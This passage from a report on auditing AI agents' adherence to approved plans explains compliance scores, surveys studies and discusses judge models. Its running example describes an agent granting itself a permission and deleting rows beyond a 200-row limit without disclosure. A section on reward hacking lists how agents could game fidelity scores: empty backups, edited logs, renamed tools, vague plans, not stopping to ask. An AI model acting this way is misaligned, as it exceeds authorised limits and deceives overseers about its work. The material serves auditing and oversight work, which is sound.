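- **Plan phase fidelity (PPF)** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the trace together. It falls when the agent does kinds of things that the plan doesn't mention.

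The overall plan compliance score (PC) is their geometric mean:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

If any of the three is 0, PC is 0 too, however high the others are.

In Run 1 (A, B, X, D, E), four of the five planned steps occurred, so PPC is 0.80. They were in the right order, so POC is also 0.80. The plan and the trace together contain six different steps, including the new permission X, so PPF is 5/6, or 0.83. PC is 0.81.

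In Run 2 (B, A, C, D, E), all five planned steps occurred and nothing else did, so PPC and PPF are both 1. The largest correctly ordered group has four steps (A, C, D and E, for example), so POC is 0.80 and PC is 0.93.

Alignment fitness is a score based on the alignment cost, the total penalty for added and skipped steps:

fitness = 1 − (alignment cost) / (worst-case cost)

In the worst case nothing matches, so every executed step counts as added and every planned step as skipped. With five of each, the worst-case cost is 10. When the auditor models the plan as a fixed sequence, both runs have a cost of 2, so both have a fitness of 1 − 2/10 = 0.80.

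| | PPC | POC | PPF | PC | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: skipped the list, granted itself a permission, deleted 340 rows | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Run 2: looked for duplicates before the backup | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

Fitness therefore doesn't distinguish a serious violation from a harmless change of order. PC ranks the runs correctly, but the gap is small. Using the plan's order terms raises Run 2 to 1.00 on every measure. The original POC formula assumes a single sequence, so the auditor has to score the trace against each permitted order and keep the best result.

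None of these scores reflects the 140 deletions above the limit, because the formulas use only the labels of the steps. If the agent in Run 1 had made the same calls but deleted only 180 rows, every number in the table would be the same.

An auditor can partly correct this by counting a step as done only if its arguments were within the plan's limits. The deletion in Run 1 then counts as a second unplanned action, and D as a second skipped step. Fitness falls to 0.60 and PC to 0.64, but both scores would be the same whether the agent had deleted 201 rows or 10,000.

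The formulas have other properties that an auditor should know about:

- **PC ignores repetition.** It depends only on the first occurrence of each phase, which suits software repair, where going back to improve a patch is normal. If the customer agent completed A to E and then deleted another 50 records, PC would still be 1. Fitness would fall to 1 − 1/11, or 0.91, because the alignment treats the second deletion as an added step.
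- **PC penalises a skipped step twice.** A step that never occurs lowers both PPC and POC. Skipping one step of five, with no other departure, gives a PC of 0.86, while doing one step out of order gives 0.93.
- **PPF depends on the labels.** Suppose the agent in Run 1 had also emailed customers. If the auditor labelled both unplanned actions X, PPF would stay at 0.83. With separate labels it would be 5/7, or 0.71.
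- **Long runs hide single departures from fitness.** An agent that carries out a plan of 100 steps perfectly and adds one unauthorised permission has a fitness of 1 − 1/201, or 0.995.

### Weighting by severity

The obvious remedy is to weight the penalties, as some alignment methods allow, but the weights depend on who sets them. Suppose the data manager gives each step a weight, which is the penalty for adding or skipping it. A colleague who grants permissions every day would choose different weights, because he regards X as routine and the list as paperwork but worries about searches at the wrong time.

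| | Data manager's weights | Colleague's weights |
|---|---|---|
| A. Back up the table | 5 | 5 |
| B. Find duplicates | 1 | 3 |
| C. Write the list | 3 | 1 |
| D. Delete the rows | 5 | 5 |
| E. Check the count | 1 | 1 |
| X. Grant a permission | 10 | 1 |
| **Fitness of Run 1** | **0.65** | **0.93** |
| **Fitness of Run 2** | **0.93** | **0.80** |

With the manager's weights, Run 1 has a penalty of 13 (10 for adding X and 3 for skipping C) out of a worst case of 37. Run 2 has a penalty of 2 out of 30, because B is the step that moved in the lowest-penalty alignment. Run 2 is clearly closer to the plan by this measure, but the colleague's weights reverse the ranking. The trace can't settle whose weights are right, since they reflect what each person cares about.

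Weights also let several minor departures count as much as a serious one. Under the manager's weights, ten harmless extra searches count as much as one unauthorised permission. She could raise the weight of X to 100, but somebody would still have to justify choosing 100 rather than 50.

The manager should at least choose the weights before anyone sees the runs, because otherwise someone could adjust the weights to get a convenient result. Forbidden effects and numerical limits are probably better left out of the score. Run 1 then fails because the agent granted itself a permission and deleted 340 rows, and the auditor reports both in words. The score covers only how much of the rest the agent did, and in what order.

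### Coding agents with a standard plan

Liu and colleagues applied their measures to 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, software that lets a language model open, edit and test the files in a programming project. Most of the analysis concerns 497 real bugs from the widely used SWE-bench Verified collection. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

Each model worked under eight settings. In one, the instructions contained the standard plan described earlier (find the bug, reproduce it with a test, patch it, validate the patch). In another they contained no plan. The other six changed the standard plan:

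- leaving out the reproducing test
- leaving out validation
- adding runs of the project's existing tests
- adding a summary of the changes at the end
- moving the patch before the reproducing test
- repeating the plan every five steps.

A program labelled the actions using fixed rules. For example, a new test counted as reproduction if the agent wrote it before editing the code, and as validation if it came afterwards. To check the program, two of the researchers labelled 320 actions without seeing its answers. Agreement was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.99. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is the maximum.)

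The sample was probably an easy one, though. It consisted of the first occurrence of each of the four phases in 20 runs per model. The total was exactly 320, so every sampled run seems to have contained all four phases, while many other runs did not. The check also provides little evidence about the labels of unplanned actions, which are often the labels an auditor most needs to get right.

Compliance varied widely between models, and the separate measures are more informative than the total. The table gives averages for runs that fixed the bug.

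| Plan in the instructions | Devstral-small: PPC, POC, PPF | DeepSeek-V3: PPC, POC, PPF |
|---|---|---|
| Standard plan, repeated every five steps | 0.99, 0.99, 0.80 | 0.81, 0.78, 0.98 |
| No reproducing test | 1.00, 1.00, 0.53 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.98 |
| Patch before reproducing test | 0.99, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.98 |
| Existing tests added | 0.96, 0.78, 1.00 | 0.56, 0.53, 1.00 |

Devstral-small did nearly everything in the plan but also did a lot that wasn't in it, while DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but left out much of the plan. Their PC scores were still close in the setting with no reproducing test, at 0.80 for Devstral-small and 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3. An auditor who saw only PC might treat the two agents alike, although Devstral-small needs tighter limits and DeepSeek-V3 needs a check for missing steps.

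In the last row, where the plan included the existing tests, all four models had a PPF of 1.00 in both failed and successful runs. The program used the label "General" for other unplanned actions, such as checking what software was installed. The perfect scores suggest that this label did not count against an agent. If the customer agent's new permission went into a similar category, Run 1 would also have a PPF of 1.00.

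### Obedience, habit and success

Agents followed much of the standard plan even when nobody had given it to them. Most Devstral-small runs still went through the four phases in order, with some other work in between, and GPT-5 mini usually did the same but without the reproducing test. The two DeepSeek models mostly found some code and patched it. The researchers think the models learned these habits in training. A high fidelity score can therefore mean that the approved plan described what the agent would have done anyway, and it doesn't show that the agent would respect an unusual limit.

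The reordered plan tested this more directly. Devstral-small still wrote its test before the patch, which put one of the four phases out of place and gave it a POC of 0.75. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents override a poor order in favour of one that works better, but habit would explain the result equally well. The override may even be useful in a coding task. In the customer plan, however, the backup comes first to protect the data, and an agent that deletes rows before making it, out of habit, could destroy data.

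The labelling rule described above also makes part of this experiment hard to interpret, because it counts any new test after a patch as validation. Unless the researchers changed the rule for this setting, an agent that followed the new order could not get credit for its reproducing test. The other models' lower scores might depend on this, but Devstral-small's result doesn't, because it clearly wrote tests before patching.

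Successful runs followed the standard plan significantly more closely than failed ones for only two models, Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance. Successful runs also followed the plan more closely for DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60) and less closely for GPT-5 mini (p = 0.285), but neither difference was significant.

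Even the significant results don't prove that compliance causes success. Under some of the altered plans, DeepSeek-R1 kept sending malformed tool calls until the software ended the run. This happened on 349 bugs when the plan had no reproducing test and on 413 when it had an added summary. Such a run completes few phases and fixes nothing, so it lowers both compliance and success. If some runs under the standard plan ended the same way, they would account for part of the link between compliance and success.

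Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, but it raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Compliance stayed about the same for the other three, so the score did not measure whatever the reminders improved in those models. Reminders add little overhead, and they seem to stop agents from straying, for instance into unrelated directories.

Liu and colleagues also tested the same settings on SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection that the models are less likely to have seen in training. Compliance was 13% lower on average, and agents often spent the run searching and patching without ever reaching validation. This result is based on only 31 of the 266 available tasks, because the models solved so few that the researchers kept only those that at least one model had solved under the standard plan. The drop could come from harder tasks, less memorised material, or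 both.

Outcomes also often vary between runs of the same plan. When the researchers ran the standard plan three times, GPT-5 mini had the same outcome all three times on 401 of the 497 bugs, and DeepSeek-R1 on only 287. Average compliance hardly changed when they restricted the analysis to the bugs with consistent outcomes.

### Agents that write their own plans

The plan in that study was the same for every bug, and the software's developers wrote it. Agents in ordinary use often write a new plan for each task, as in the customer example. Oota and colleagues, in September 2026, tested whether agents carry out such plans. They used three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) and four benchmarks:

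- ALFWorld, with 134 household tasks in a simulated home described in text
- Mind2Web, with 1,341 tasks on websites
- WebArena, with 204 tasks on websites
- SWE-bench Verified, with 500 bugs.

In the main condition, the model wrote a plan, and a general-purpose agent received it as part of its instructions. The agent chose one action at a time and was free to depart from the plan. After the run, a program removed text that didn't describe an action from the plan and matched the remaining steps to the trace using fixed rules. A run passed only if every step that could be matched appeared in the planned order. Extra actions did not count against it, so an agent that searched two countertops before finding a mug could still pass.

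This check is stricter than PC about missing steps. A single one fails the run, so Run 1 would fail because it has no list. It is more lenient about extra steps, so a run of A, B, C, X, D, E would pass, even with the new permission. The program also didn't check whether each action worked.

| Share of runs that kept the plan's order | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
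| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% across three benchmarks. That range leaves out WebArena, where the agents did better, and doesn't fit the 12.1% for Gemma on SWE-bench Verified. The text also gives higher figures for WebArena than the table does. The table is the better source because it reports each model separately.

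Agents followed the order of steps much less often when plans were longer. On ALFWorld, they kept the order in 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, depending on the model, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and close to 0% of plans with eight to ten. On Mind2Web, the share fell from 62–73% for the shortest plans to 4–11% for plans of more than ten steps. Some groups of long plans were very small.

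Under an all-or-nothing check, pass rates would fall somewhat as plans get longer even if the agents were equally reliable at every step. An agent with an 80% chance of doing each step in order would pass 33% of plans with five steps and 11% of plans with ten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate on ALFWorld falls at roughly the rate this calculation implies between plans of four or five steps and plans of six or seven. The other two models' pass rates fall much more steeply, so something else must also go wrong on longer plans. One possibility is the limit of 24 actions per run, which leaves less room for mistakes when the plan is long.

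The program's accuracy at identifying runs that kept to their plans is also uncertain. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs. They agreed on 71, for a kappa of only 0.35, and the program's agreement with each of them was about the same (0.31 and 0.34). Oota and colleagues find this reassuring because the program does no worse than a person. But the low agreement between the two people also means that people often can't agree on whether a run followed a plan written in loose prose. The kappa of 0.99 in the coding study doesn't contradict this, because labelling a single action is much easier than judging a whole run.

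### Making the software enforce the plan

Oota and colleagues then built four executors, programs that control which part of the plan the model works on next. The predefined executor follows one fixed plan. The sequential executor lets the model revise the rest of the plan after each step. The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals for separate workers. The search executor carries out up to four plans, starting afresh for each, and a judge model picks the best result.

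The abstract highlights large gains in success, but they come mainly from the more elaborate executors. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Share of tasks solved | Plan in the instructions only | Predefined executor | Best of the four executors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48.0% | 55.6% | 91.8% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
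| WebArena | 47.2% | 37.2% | 58.0% (search) |

The predefined executor comes closest to carrying out a plan that a person has approved. For this model its gains were small, and on WebArena it did worse than the agent that was free to depart from its plan. Gemma gained far more on ALFWorld, where its success rate rose from 15.3% to 51.5%. Search would be unusable for many real jobs because some actions, such as deleting customer records, can't be undone and tried four different ways to find the best attempt.

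The extra attempts don't fully explain search's advantage. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried each task three times without a plan and solved 60.0% of the tasks at least once, compared with 91.8% for search. But on WebArena, three attempts reached 59.4%, slightly more than search.

The paper counts runs under these executors as faithful "by construction", since the software controls the order of steps. That is reasonable for order, but the agents often didn't finish their plans. On ALFWorld, they completed the whole plan in 54–73% of tasks with the predefined executor and 30–41% with the hierarchical one. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed an average of 1.4 out of 4.8 steps under the predefined executor, and the whole plan in only 1% of tasks. Even when told that software enforced the plan, an auditor should check how much of it the agent carried out.

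### Newer agents and plans that people approved

Neither study measured how often the best current agents depart from plans that a person has approved, which is what an auditor would most like to know. Both tested models much weaker than the strongest of late 2026, and in both, nobody approved the plan before the agent received it. Stronger models may follow plans more reliably, but they also get longer and harder jobs.

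In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected. In 763 of these (11.5%), the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user. In one paraphrased complaint, the user approves the plan and the agent "quietly does something else".

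The 11.5% is a share of complaints and can't be converted into a share of runs. People post about failures they notice and are annoyed by. The language model that sorted the posts also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found no relation between how often a type of failure appeared on Reddit and how many of the users had experienced it. The users also rated the more serious failures as harder to notice, so complaints may leave out some of the worst departures.

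Reports of agents failing to follow plans or instructions fell from 31% to 21% of all reported failures over the 18 months. Better models are one plausible explanation, but the share would also fall if users reported more failures of other kinds. Reports of agents that keep running without making progress or use too many resources did rise.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents stay within limits, rather than whether they follow planned steps. It estimates that eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed within a limit stated by a person in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, on tasks designed so that the agent could succeed only by breaking the limit. These figures are better evidence of how agents behave under pressure than of how they behave in ordinary work, where they can usually finish the job without breaking a limit.

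Forgetting can't explain every departure. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), researchers told agents that were setting up software not to replace missing components with invented ones. The instruction reduced violations but didn't eliminate them, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small, but an agent that restates a limit correctly may still break it, so auditors shouldn't accept a restatement of the plan as evidence of compliance.

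### When the score becomes the target

A fidelity score, like a reviewer's approval, is subject to Goodhart's law. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) points out that an agent "trained or prompted" to maximise a score looks for actions that raise it. A company could therefore cause this problem without training, by telling its agent to keep its plan compliance above 0.95.

Getting a high PC on the customer plan without serving its purpose is not difficult:

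| What the agent does | PC | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a backup table with no rows in it, then does B to E | 1.00 | There is no usable backup |
| Does A to E for one record, then deletes 300 more | 1.00 | The later deletions are not on the list |
| Grants itself a permission inside the script that deletes the rows | 1.00 | The auditor labels the whole script D |
| Finds 230 duplicates and carries on to E without asking | 1.00 | The plan required it to stop |
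| Finds 230 duplicates, stops after C and asks | 0.71 | Nothing |

The last two rows are the most worrying. The agent that stops correctly has done three of the five steps, so PPC and POC are both 0.60. An agent under pressure to raise this score would learn not to ask. The auditor can fix this by scoring the run against the branch of the plan that applies, which ends after C, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

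An agent that writes its own plan can score well even more easily by making the plan so vague that almost any run gets a PC of 1.

This behaviour is generally called reward hacking, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two overlapping kinds. In the first, the agent follows the scoring rules but defeats their purpose, as in the table. In the second, it exploits a fault in its surroundings. An agent scored on fidelity could do this by editing the log, or by renaming a tool so that the program labels calls to it differently.

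Both kinds occur in tests that score agents on their tasks. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports agents that deliberately chose a temporary recovery over a lasting repair because it would pass the checks. In an earlier version of one of its tasks, an agent ran its own code on the system that graded it. Users report similar behaviour in ordinary work. Mittal and colleagues classed 127 of the failures (1.9%) as passing a check without achieving its purpose, such as marking support tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

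These cases all concern scores for completing a task. Agents would probably treat a fidelity score the same way, since the pressure is the same, but this is an inference.

Developers already use agreement between plan and action in training. *PACT* (2026) describes a method for agents that operate programs by clicking and typing on a screen. Software checks whether each action matches the agent's stated plan. A click, for example, must land within one unit of the stated point on a grid that runs from 0 to 999. When the plan was right but the action didn't match it, the method protects the plan while correcting the action. An agent rewarded only for agreement could instead learn to change its plan to fit what it was going to do. The safeguard requires a known correct action for each step, and an approved plan for a new task doesn't include these.

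Closing each loophole as it appears may not be enough. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) observes that after each fix, new forms of gaming tend to appear in whatever nobody is measuring. For instance, if the auditor penalises oversized deletions, an agent under pressure might overwrite the unwanted records with blanks instead of deleting them. Comparing the actual effects with the expected end state would catch this, because the comparison doesn't depend on what the agent's actions are called.

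Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal rather than "a maximized objective", partly because agents sometimes have good reason to adapt a plan. During a run, for example, a falling score could trigger a reminder. In an audit, reviewers can use the score to choose which traces to open. A reviewer who opened the trace with a PC of 0.71 would see within a minute that the agent had stopped to ask.

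## Judging whether a departure matters

Step matching gives an auditor a list of departures, and a fidelity score can help them choose which traces to open. Someone still has to decide which departures matter and what to do about them. Five questions settle most cases:

1. Did the agent touch a resource, or use or grant a permission, outside the plan?
2. Did it exceed a limit in the plan?
3. Can anyone undo the effect?
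4. Did the agent disclose the departure?
5. Would the approver have accepted it if the agent had asked?

Questions one and two come first because an auditor can usually answer them from the structured plan and the log, without relying on opinion. If the answer to either is yes, the departure counts as drift, even if it turns out to be harmless. The plan's requirements about the order of steps count as limits here, so an agent that deletes rows without first making the required backup has exceeded a limit, even if every row was approved for deletion. The auditor uses the other three questions to decide how serious the departure is and what should happen next.

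For the first question, the auditor should compare the run with the plan, not with the permissions on the agent's account. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents can respect every permission and still exceed the task. It also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so the auditor should closely examine the calls that follow a blocked one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives an example in which the result alone would mislead an auditor. An agent preparing a report can process the records itself or send them to an outside service. The report may look the same, but in the second case another company has received the data.

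An auditor needs a scale to judge whether a departure matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, so that software can decide which ones need a person's approval. According to the paper, a coarse scale blocks safe actions, while a very fine one is a burden to maintain. Three grades are probably enough for an audit: the company can undo the effect completely, it can undo it at some loss, or nobody can undo it. Deleted rows with a good backup belong in the first grade and a sent email in the last. An auditor should also consider what followed from the action. For example, revoking a permission doesn't retrieve data the agent copied while it had access.

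Disclosure counts only if the approver would see it and could tell from it what happened. A data manager who reads "Duplicates removed" wouldn't learn that the agent deleted 340 rows. An agent may stay silent without intending to deceive, because if it lost the limit when its context was compacted, it wouldn't know it had anything to disclose. Disclosure doesn't authorise a departure, but it gives the approver a chance to repair the damage early.

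The last question, whether the approver would have agreed to the departure, is the hardest because nobody asked at the time. The best method is to ask the approver now, describing the action as it looked beforehand without revealing the outcome, because a good result makes almost any departure look acceptable. Past approvals are weaker evidence than they seem. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. If the approver can't be reached, the auditor should record the answer as "unknown".

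### The two example runs

Suppose the agent ended both customer-records runs with the message "Duplicates removed, count checked".

| Question | Run 1: skipped the list, granted itself a permission, deleted 340 rows | Run 2: looked for duplicates before the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the plan's resources or permissions? | Yes, the new permission | No |
| Over a limit? | Yes, 340 rows against 200, and no list | No |
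| Can anyone undo it? | The deletions, from the backup. The permission, but perhaps not everything the agent did with it | Nothing to undo |
| Disclosed? | No | No |
| Would she have accepted it? | The deletions perhaps, the permission probably not | Yes |

Run 2 isn't a departure under the structured plan, which allows A and B in either order. If the manager had approved the five steps as a fixed sequence, it would be a departure, but it still wouldn't matter that the agent didn't report it. Reporting every swapped look-up would make it hard for her to find the reports she needs to read.

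### What each verdict triggers

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Note it | The agent stayed within the plan's resources and limits, and the approver wouldn't mind | Run 2, under a fixed sequence |
| Seek approval after the fact | The agent went outside the plan, but the approver might well have agreed | The invoice agent checks the ledger because the bank feed is down |
| Roll back | The approver rejects the change, and somebody can undo it | The agent's new permission |
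| Notify those affected | The effect reached other people, or nobody can undo it | Eleven reminders emailed to customers |
| Tighten the plan | The plan left the point open, or the same departure keeps recurring | Agents regularly export the table because the copying tool fails |

One run can trigger several of these, so the auditor should judge each departure separately. In Run 1, the permission is the most urgent because the agent's account may still have it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends examining which unauthorised effects remain possible as well as what the agent did. Somebody should revoke the permission, then search the logs for everything the account did with it.

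The deletions take more work because the agent never wrote the list that the auditor would compare them with. The auditor can instead repeat the search for duplicates on the backup. Suppose 325 of the deleted rows were duplicates and 15 were not. Somebody restores the 15, and the manager decides whether to accept the loss of the other 325. Restoring the whole backup would be simpler but would erase any changes colleagues have made since. The auditor should copy the logs before restoring anything, since a rollback can also remove evidence, as it could have in the Replit case.

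If the manager accepts the 325 deletions, the approval record needs a separate, timestamped entry for her acceptance, or it will look as if she had agreed beforehand. Accepting them afterwards is also a weaker form of consent, because refusing would mean having to undo finished work. A manager who accepts every departure afterwards may just want to avoid that trouble.

A tighter plan wouldn't have prevented the departure in Run 1, because the limit of 200 deletions was already clear. The company needs an account that can't grant permissions and software that blocks deletions above the limit.

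### Who may change the plan

Both runs are fairly easy to judge because the approved plan stayed the same. But agents often replan, and people disagree about whether an auditor should score a run against the agent's latest plan or the last one a person approved.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding agents' mistakes that uses the latest plan, checking the actions against each "planned (or replanned) step". It separately checks whether a new plan deals with the problem that prompted it. Using the latest plan suits a developer who wants to know why an agent failed, and it avoids penalising an agent for abandoning a plan that no longer makes sense. Some plans also can't be complete when a person approves them, because the agent hasn't yet found the relevant facts.

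However, this approach fails if the agent silently revises the plan. Suppose the agent in Run 1 found 340 duplicates and wrote a new plan in its own notes, which the manager never saw. The new plan was to back up the table, find the duplicates, get a permission for bulk deletion, delete every duplicate, and check the count. The run's plan compliance rises from 0.81 to 1.00 when scored against this plan, because it doesn't require a list or set a limit.

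On the opposing view, only a person can change the standard that a run is judged against. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) applies this view to customer-service agents. Before the agent makes a change that needs approval, software shows the customer the exact action and its consequences. If either is later altered, the customer has to approve again. Each approval allows the action to be carried out once. The software writes the confirmation text, so the agent can't word it to its own advantage. A customer who gives a reason for cancelling an order hasn't yet agreed to the cancellation. Similarly, what the agent discovers during a run may be a good reason to change the plan, but it doesn't authorise the change.

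The weakness of this view is that people stop reading what they are asked to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an announcement about its coding agent, reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests for a single permission. Some of this difference is expected because a whole plan contains more to disagree with. But 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic published these figures to justify a product that asks less often, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

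*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows anything in the script. When a manager approves each revised plan without reading it, the agent in effect chooses the standard its work is judged against, but the approval record wrongly suggests that she chose it.

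Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, take a position between the two. A person approves a structured description of the task, including its resources, obligations, forbidden states and permitted sequences of actions. The agent may then replan without asking, as long as nothing the new plan could do falls outside what remains of the approved task. If the agent has already deleted 150 of a permitted 200 rows, no new plan may delete more than 50. Software checks each new plan before it takes effect. It rejects the plan if it finds a violation or can't determine whether there is one, and suspends the work for fresh authorisation if the policy or the relevant data has changed. A change to the approved task itself requires starting again.

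In the main example, an agent is repairing a failed software release. It may select an unreviewed version, but it must record a review before directing customers to that version. After selecting the version, the agent writes a new plan that omits the review and redefines success as "production responds". Each remaining action is permitted on its own, but the software checking the plan rejects it before any customer reaches the unreviewed version.

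Zhu and Wang tested this on 48 cases of drift and 48 matching harmless ones. Their software prevented every forbidden state and let all the harmless cases finish. A rival method that checked sequences of actions allowed every operation in 11 of the drift cases, where the violation lay elsewhere, such as in the resources used. However, Zhu and Wang assembled the cases themselves, in a small world where every action has an exact definition. They didn't test translating a person's request into equally exact terms, which Dantas and colleagues found to be the bottleneck.

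*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a simpler version for a laboratory. A scientist approves, once, the samples the agent may use, the objective, the number of injections and the method. Software then checks every submission to the instrument against those terms.

Auditors have to judge the agent's actions against the last plan a person accepted, because only that plan has a person's authority. It can list changes the agent may make alone, such as splitting a deletion into batches. The agent's later plans are still worth keeping because they may explain a departure. A revised plan also counts as disclosure if the manager saw it in time, even if she never answered.

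### Using a judge model where rules fail

A program can count deleted rows, but it can't easily determine whether the agent disclosed the deletions in its closing message, or whether an export to a secure file is as good as the backup the plan required. An auditor with many runs to check may give such questions to a judge model. The auditing software supplies the rule, the relevant log entries and a scoring guide, and the model returns a verdict with reasons.

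Early results were poor. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 traces of agents searching for information or repairing software. Expert annotators marked 841 errors in them, an average of more than five per trace. When models had to find each error and name its type, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Later scores are much higher, but only for systems that split the analysis into parts. *AgentCompass* (2025) used several stages of analysis. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, had GPT-5.4 judge each step separately and added some checks on the whole trace. The table shows the share of reported errors that matched a human label in both location and type.

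| Judge | Search traces | Software traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace at once | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| AgentCompass | 23.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step (Madvil and colleagues) | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The same model did far better when it judged one step at a time, so the method matters more here than the choice of model. But the measure counts only the errors a judge reports, so a judge could score well by reporting a few obvious errors and missing the rest. On a measure of error types that penalises misses, the gap between the two uses of GPT-5.4 is much smaller (0.55 against 0.43 on search traces, and 0.70 against 0.50 on software traces). Madvil and colleagues also work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools.

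The human labels also had faults. In one trace, the agent repeatedly called a tool with malformed arguments. The annotators blamed the tool's step the first two times and the model's step after that. The categories "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" overlap so much that one skipped search received both labels. No judge could match such labels perfectly, and an auditor who writes categories for a judge should expect the same problems.

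### Agent GPA

Agent GPA (goal, plan, action), a method that Jia and colleagues developed largely at the data company Snowflake, replaces one general judge with several specialised ones. One judge checks whether the agent achieved the goal. Others assess the quality of the plan, the choice of tools, adherence to the plan and the tool calls themselves. Two more check the whole run for faulty reasoning and wasted effort.

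On 59 search traces from TRAIL, which contained 281 human-labelled errors, the specialised judges together identified 267 (95%) and located 241 (86%). A single judge identified at most 154 and located at most 138. Some of this advantage may come from having more judges, since the group succeeds if any one of them identifies the error. The figures also depend on who marks the results. Human reviewers credited the tool-call judge with 96.9% of the errors in its area, but the same instructions scored only 78.6% with an automatic marker.

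These are all measures of recall, the share of real errors that a judge finds. A judge that flagged every step would have perfect recall but be useless, so an auditor also needs to know how many false alarms a judge raises. Jia and colleagues do report precision, the share of a judge's reports that are correct. For plan adherence, the part closest to an audit of an approved plan, recall was 0.89 but precision was only 0.52, which at face value means that nearly half of that judge's reports were wrong. Jia and colleagues argue that its true precision is probably higher, because the judges also found real errors that the human annotators had missed.

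The paper's figures suggest that the plan-adherence judge's "false alarms" were real errors that another judge was meant to catch. Of the 281 labelled errors, 65 concerned plan adherence. A recall of 0.89 means that the judge caught 58 of these, and a precision of 0.52 then implies about 53 incorrect reports. These numbers produce the paper's accuracy of 0.79 only if there were about 281 cases in total, so the cases were probably the labelled errors themselves. The figures for the other five judges in the same table fit this reading too. If this reading is right, the results don't show how often a judge flags a step where nothing went wrong, which an auditor needs to know.

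The judges' agreement with human scores averaged 73% on the search traces, ranging from 36% for wasted effort to 88% for faulty reasoning. Agreement on plan adherence was 86%. On Snowflake's own data-analysis agent, agreement averaged 82%, but that test used only 17 traces and two of the judges.

Jia and colleagues also ran each judge five times on the same search traces and measured its consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Alpha was 0.63 for plan quality, 0.83 for plan adherence and 0.93 for wasted effort. The wasted-effort judge was the most consistent but agreed least with people, so getting the same verdict repeatedly doesn't show that it is correct.

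The plan judges also need a plan as input. Neither the software-repair agent nor Snowflake's agent had recorded one in its trace, so the researchers had to leave those judges out. An auditor with an approval record can supply the plan separately. This should be the approved version, because Agent GPA otherwise scores the agent against the agent's own revisions of the plan.

### Measuring false alarms

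The simplest way to measure false alarms is to include runs with nothing wrong in them. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-service desk with a scripted agent that always acts correctly, then planted one fault at a time in copies of its runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Such faults are called seeded deviations and are used to measure how many departures an audit catches. The set had 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones.

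A judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply did not detect the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of faulty runs, but it flagged the clean versions of the same runs exactly as often. When the same model saw every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the clean runs. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged 99% of the faults but also every clean run.

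Even after a hundred clean runs, the successful judge's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs contained a fault, only about 55% of the judge's reports would be correct. The test faults were also single edits to a scripted run, and real drift may be harder to spot.

Mohammadi also added invented promises to the agent's reply, using four different sentences. The successful judge caught one of the sentences every time but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A person should therefore read the agent's closing message when deciding whether the agent disclosed a departure.

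### AgentPex

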